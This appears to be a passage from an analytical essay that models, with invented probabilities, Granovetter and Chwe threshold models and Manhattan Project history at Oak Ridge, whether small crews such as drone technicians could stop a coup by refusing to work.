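Suppose a crew has N members, the plotter needs m of them, and each refuses with probability q, whatever the others do. The veto succeeds if fewer than m are still working, which takes at least N − m + 1 refusals. The number of refusals follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin.

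If the plotter needs 700 of 1,000 soldiers or 14 of 20 technicians, he can do without 30% of either group, so a veto requires 301 soldiers or seven technicians to refuse.

| Chance that each person refuses (q) | Chance of a veto by the soldiers | Chance of a veto by the technicians |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically zero | 0.2% |
| 20% | Practically zero | 9% |
| 30% | 48% | 39% |
| 40% | Practically certain | 75% |
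| 50% | Practically certain | 94% |

In a group of 1,000, the share who refuse is nearly always close to q. When q is 20%, about 200 soldiers refuse, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 40, so 301 refusals are practically impossible. The share varies much more in a crew of 20. At the same rate, four refusals are expected, but there is about a 9% chance of seven or more.

A small crew is therefore more likely than a large one to stop a coup that most people would go along with, and less likely to stop one that many people would resist. Neither difference is a strong reason to think technicians are too few to matter.

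The near-certain results for the soldiers assume that each soldier decides independently, so that individual differences average out in a large group. The effect of an event that influences everyone at once doesn't average out. Suppose a court declares the coup illegal, and there is an even chance that the news reaches the group in time. If it does, q is 60%, and if it doesn't, q is 20%. The average is still 40%, but the soldiers' chance of a veto falls from almost 100% to about 50%, and the technicians' from 75% to 54%.

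### Choosing the crew

If the ruler replaces the 20 technicians with loyal ones who each have only a 1% chance of refusing, the chance of a veto drops below one in a billion. That figure is only illustrative, because an attack on the town where the crew's families live could change all their minds together. But the ruler doesn't need 20 loyal technicians. If he is certain of ten and the others each have a 40% chance of refusing, a veto would need at least seven of those others to refuse, and the chance of that is about 5%.

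At q = 40%, going from 1,000 soldiers to 20 technicians cut the chance of a veto from practically certain to 75%, and selection then cut it to almost nothing. The small number of technicians therefore matters mainly because it makes selection possible. To be as safe with the soldiers, the coup leader would need about 700 he could be sure of.

But the coup leader can choose only among people who can do the job. Suppose 40% of technicians would refuse, and he has a loyalty test that is right 80% of the time for both loyal and disloyal technicians. About 14% of those who pass would still refuse, which gives a crew of 20 only about a 2% chance of a veto. To fill the 20 posts, however, he would have to test about 36 trained technicians. If the country has only 20 and he dismisses everyone who fails, he will be left with about 11, three fewer than he needs to fly his drones.

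The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had to compete for scarce skills. Its contractors employed 120,000 people at the peak. *General Personnel*, an official history by the Manhattan District, reports that chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians were as hard to recruit as the much larger number of workers with more common skills. The project had to ask draft boards to spare young scientists and technicians, because losing them could have crippled the work. Yet before the first bomb fell on Japan, it had also individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical men for its military unit. A government with several years to prepare could presumably find 20 drone technicians, unless the skill was extremely rare.

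Howard Gest had just earned a degree in bacteriology when he joined the project. In his memoir, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he recalls that one of his former chemistry instructors telephoned and invited him to join the secret work. He worked on the chemistry of plutonium. In July 1945, he signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. Recruiting through personal acquaintance had brought in an able chemist who still had his own opinions about what the work was for.

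Reserves can also weaken a veto, even if they are no more loyal than the original crew. In the earlier example, 20 technicians each have a 40% chance of refusing. If the plotter adds ten equally skilled reserves with the same chance of refusing, he still needs 14 people but has 30 to draw on, so a veto takes 17 refusals instead of seven. The chance of a veto falls from 75% to about 5%. With only five reserves, it would be about 27%. The reserves must already be trained and close at hand, as the replacements were in the strikes that governments broke. If few people have the skill, the plotter will have trouble finding reserves, just as he will have trouble being selective about the crew.

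### When people watch one another

People usually look at what others are doing before deciding whether to refuse. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes. He expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, because they risk more if few others strike.

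He imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two others to be rioting first.

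The two crowds are so alike that a survey of their opinions would hardly distinguish them, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lunatic. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what a group's members wanted from what the group did. Even if a ground crew kept loading drones during a coup, most of its members might have been ready to stop.

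In Singh's theory of coups, people also act on what they expect others to do, but thresholds allow for differences in how many others must refuse before each person will. In the crew of 20, seven refusals are enough to stop the coup. If there is one technician for each threshold from 0 to 6, the refusals will reach seven even if the other 13 would never refuse. If the technician with threshold 1 is on leave, the refusals may stop at one.

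Seeing others refuse can greatly raise the chance of a veto. Suppose each technician has a 20% chance of being willing to refuse alone, a 30% chance of being willing to refuse after seeing three others do so, and a 50% chance of being unwilling to refuse at all. If all the refusals look like broken pumps, only the first kind of technician will refuse, and the chance of a veto is the 9% in the table. If the whole crew can see who has refused, the chance rises to about 77%. If the crew works in four teams of five that can't see one another, it is about 13%, because three people who would refuse alone are seldom in the same team.

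These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show what a technician gives up by disguising a refusal as a fault. They also don't account for the discouraging effect of seeing others obey. A technician who meant to refuse may go back to work when he sees everyone else still loading.

Small groups are also more likely to contain nobody who will refuse first. If one person in 100 would refuse alone, a randomly chosen group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such person. The chance is 82% for a group of 20 and practically zero for a group of 1,000.

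Random behaviour can get a large group started even when it has no natural leader. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020) reports simulations in which people sometimes acted against their own thresholds, with an average error rate of about 3%. With thresholds spread the same way around an average of 25%, groups of 1,000 all joined in within about ten rounds, and groups of 100 within about 25 rounds. Groups of ten were still very unpredictable after 100 rounds. They had fewer people who might act out of character and were more likely to have wide gaps between one threshold and the next.

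A round in a simulation has no fixed length, so these results don't show how many hours a real crew would need. But they suggest that small crews depend more on who is on duty, and a coup may leave time for only a few rounds.

Technicians who work together every day are also friends, which affects how much they influence one another. Granovetter gave the example of a man who will join a riot once half of a crowd of 100 has done so. Only 48 have joined, so he would hold back if he counted everyone equally. But he knows 20 of the people there, including 15 who have joined. If he gives his friends twice the weight of strangers, he perceives the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. Friendship can also stop refusals from spreading. When Granovetter's team added friendships to the crowd in which all 100 people would otherwise have rioted, the most common result in most of the simulations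 was a single rioter.

### What the workers at Oak Ridge knew

Compartmentalization could lower the chance of a veto even when people are willing to refuse. Suppose 40% of the crew would refuse if they understood what a flight was for, but each has only a 50% chance of finding out in time. The effective refusal rate is then 20%, and the chance of a veto falls from 75% to 9%.

Oak Ridge, the secret Tennessee town where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, is the best-known test of whether a large workforce can stay ignorant of what it is working on. About 75,000 people lived there during the war. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that the vast majority of workers there had no idea what they were working on. One woman in a laundry held clean uniforms up to an instrument and sent them back if it clicked. She learned only after the army had used the bomb that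 she had been checking for radiation. A man in one of the plants spent three years watching a dial and turning a valve whenever the needle reached 100.

Even trained scientists could arrive at Oak Ridge knowing very little about the work. In the Nuclear Museum's *Life at Oak Ridge*, the chemist Bill Wilcox recalls that when he asked his recruiter whether the work would involve organic, inorganic or physical chemistry, the recruiter said it was secret.

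Some accounts exaggerate how little the workers knew. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* says that none of Oak Ridge's workers knew what they were working on, and cites a 1945 estimate in *Life* magazine that perhaps only a thousand people knew the work involved atoms. Gest calls it a "ridiculous mythology" that almost no one knew. His own division prepared radioactive barium for the bomb designers at Los Alamos, and its members could hardly have done so without knowing they were working with atoms. But he agrees that the project mystified ordinary workers, who saw huge quantities of material go into the plants and nothing come out.

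What people knew depended largely on their jobs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, complained that the weekly colloquium at Los Alamos covered too much of the overall work. According to a history on the website of OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, compromised by letting scientists attend but not technicians. If drone bases work similarly, it will be easier to keep information from a loader than from an engineer who has to understand the whole system to repair it.

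Secrecy hampered the Manhattan District's efforts to reduce absenteeism and turnover, because it could not tell workers how important their jobs were. One worker at Oak Ridge watched two smokestacks for two months without seeing any smoke, then told his supervisor, "There's something funny going on around here and I'm getting out." The stacks were drawing in fresh air. To raise morale, the town organized sports, including ten softball leagues with 81 teams. A ruler who needs a crew for years may also lose people because their work makes no sense to them, though a plotter who needs his crew for one night can ignore morale.

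Information about the atomic bomb project also leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites a declassified official history that records over 1,500 investigations of information reaching unauthorized people. Most of these cases seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, clergymen in the South were preaching about the energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

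Every worker had to sign a pledge of silence, but the official history says people kept the secret largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. The fact that so many people kept a secret should therefore reassure a plotter less than it might seem to. Many Oak Ridge workers who had doubts stayed quiet because they believed they were helping to win a war. A drone technician with doubts about a coup might have no such reason to stay quiet, unless the plotter had convinced him that the country was under attack.

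When workers at Oak Ridge learned that they had helped make the atomic bomb, most of them celebrated. People honked their car horns and danced in the streets. Mary Lowe Michel told the Nuclear Museum that she sat in her dormitory room and cried, and that it bothered her to have played even a very small part. Oak Ridge is good evidence that thousands of people can do skilled work for years without knowing its purpose. But most of these workers would probably have carried on if they had known, so the case does little to show that ignorance prevents refusals.

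### When force appears in the streets

The government revealed Oak Ridge's purpose only after it had used the bomb, when the workers could no longer affect the decision. In a coup, technicians would probably hear the news while the plotter still needed them, but they might not know which side their work was helping. Oak Ridge's workers likewise knew about the war but not how their work contributed to it. A commander at a provincial base could admit that there was fighting in the capital but falsely claim that the drones were going to defend the parliament.

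The chance of a veto also depends on whether people find out together. In the earlier example, each technician had a separate 50% chance of learning the truth in time, and the chance of a veto was 9%. Suppose instead that they share a television, so that either all of them find out in time or none of them do, again with a 50% chance. The chance of a veto rises to about 38%, even though the same number of people learn the truth on average. Compartmentalization may therefore protect a plotter more by preventing people from finding out together than by keeping any one person ignorant.

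Attempts to isolate people can give a secret away. In 1945, the authorities suddenly banned telephone calls to Los Alamos from Oak Ridge and the project's laboratory in Chicago. The physicist Leo Szilard concluded that a test of the bomb must be close, and wrote the petition that Gest signed. Technicians whose phones stop working on the night of a coup might similarly conclude that something is happening, or they might think the network has failed.

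Szilard's petition suggests how much people who do understand their work can achieve under tight security. Scientists at Oak Ridge had already formed an association to discuss the bomb's implications, and Gest found 67 of their signatures in the National Archives. But the petition was dated 17 July, the day after the first test, and it asked the president for a decision without threatening to stop work. Groves had it sent through several officials, and it reached the office of the Secretary of War on 1 August, while the Secretary and Truman were both in Europe. An assistant put it in a secret file, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

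Ordinary workers had less opportunity to organize. Project officials sat in on union meetings and, with permission, checked some of the unions' official messages for secrets. The Manhattan District opened the Oak Ridge site to unions only in spring 1946. By contrast, the engine workers at East Kilbride already had a union when they found out whose engines they were repairing.

Isolated technicians can still refuse at the same time if each would refuse alone, but those who need company must know that others would join them. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe a model by Chwe (1999) in which people know the thresholds only of those who talk to them. Suppose that two technicians would each refuse if the other did. If they have never spoken, neither can count on the other, so both keep working. If only one has told the other, the listener knows that his colleague would refuse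 with company, but the colleague doesn't know this about him and keeps working. The listener can work this out, so he keeps working too. They can rely on each other only if each has told the other.

A public appeal could replace some of these conversations, as it did in the Dutch railway strike of 1944. An elected president who could still broadcast could tell every ground crew in the country to stop work, and the technicians wouldn't have to find one another first. Each would know that the others had probably heard the appeal, but not how many would follow it.
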